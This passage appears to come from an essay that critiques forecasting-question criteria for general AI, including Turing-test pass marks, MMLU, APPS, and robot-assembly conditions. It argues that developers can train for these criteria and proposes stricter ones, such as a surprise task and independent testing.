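| The system has 100 hours to learn an unpublished game from the screen and controls, at normal speed and without saved games. It must explore as much as the median person does in the same time. | Published guides, pauses and reloading | Training on many similar games |
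| One model in one harness does all of this, plus a fifth task that the testers reveal that day. | A single network trained only for the four named tests | A fifth task that happens to suit the system |
| Independent testers run and publish every attempt, and the developers disclose any work aimed at these tests. | Developers' own claims and the best of many attempts | Incomplete disclosure, and developers who never enter |

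A system with a 36% chance of fooling each judge, GPT-4.5's rate without a persona, has only about a 3% chance of passing with 50 judges, compared with about 30% with the three-judge panel described earlier. The Winograd clause no longer has a 90% threshold because getting 90% of pairs right would require the machine to outperform a typical person. People score about 92% on single sentences, so they get about 85% of pairs right if their errors are independent.

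The exam clause drops the limit of ten SAT exams, which restricted training less than it seemed to. The original wording, in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), allows training on any other math problems "arguably distinct from SAT exams". A developer could train a model on thousands of very similar problems and still comply.

The fifth task, the surprise, probably adds the most evidence. Suppose a general system passes the first four tests with probability 0.95 and a heavily prepared narrow one with probability 0.5, as in the earlier example. If they then pass the surprise task with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the likelihood ratio for passing everything rises from 1.9 to 15.2. A forecaster who started with a 10% probability that the system is general would go to 63% instead of 17%. These probabilities are guesses, and the narrow system's 0.1 would be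 much higher if the testers chose another written exam as the surprise.

### The stricter question

Metaculus's harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also has four conditions for a single unified system:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people;
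- answer an average of at least 90% of questions correctly on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, with one answer per problem.

These conditions are harder to meet than the original four, but most are no harder to engineer for. MMLU and APPS are fixed public tests, so developers can train for them and may have trained on the answers. The question names the model car, so a company could have its robot practice on that kit. A single demonstration is enough, and the question doesn't limit the number of attempts. A robot that succeeds only one time in 20 has a 90% chance of at least one success in 45 attempts. The developers' own statement can still resolve the question.

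The minimum of 75% in every MMLU subject usefully protected against uneven ability, but it is missing from the March 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Without it, a system could reach 90% overall by averaging 98% in 50 of MMLU's 57 subjects and 33%, only slightly better than guessing, in the other seven.

The Turing test is the real improvement. It lasts two hours, like the interviews in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, and judges must ask difficult questions designed to favor the human participants. But the question's criteria don't specify how many judges are needed or what share of them the machine has to fool, which leaves much to the judgment of the site's administrators.

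Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* requires every judge and human participant to be an expert on AI and its weaknesses and to try to make the machine fail. But the pass mark is low. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the people, so with five people it has to beat only one. A judge who ranked all six at random would put the machine above at least one person 83% of the time, so the test is hard only if the judges can tell the machine from the people.
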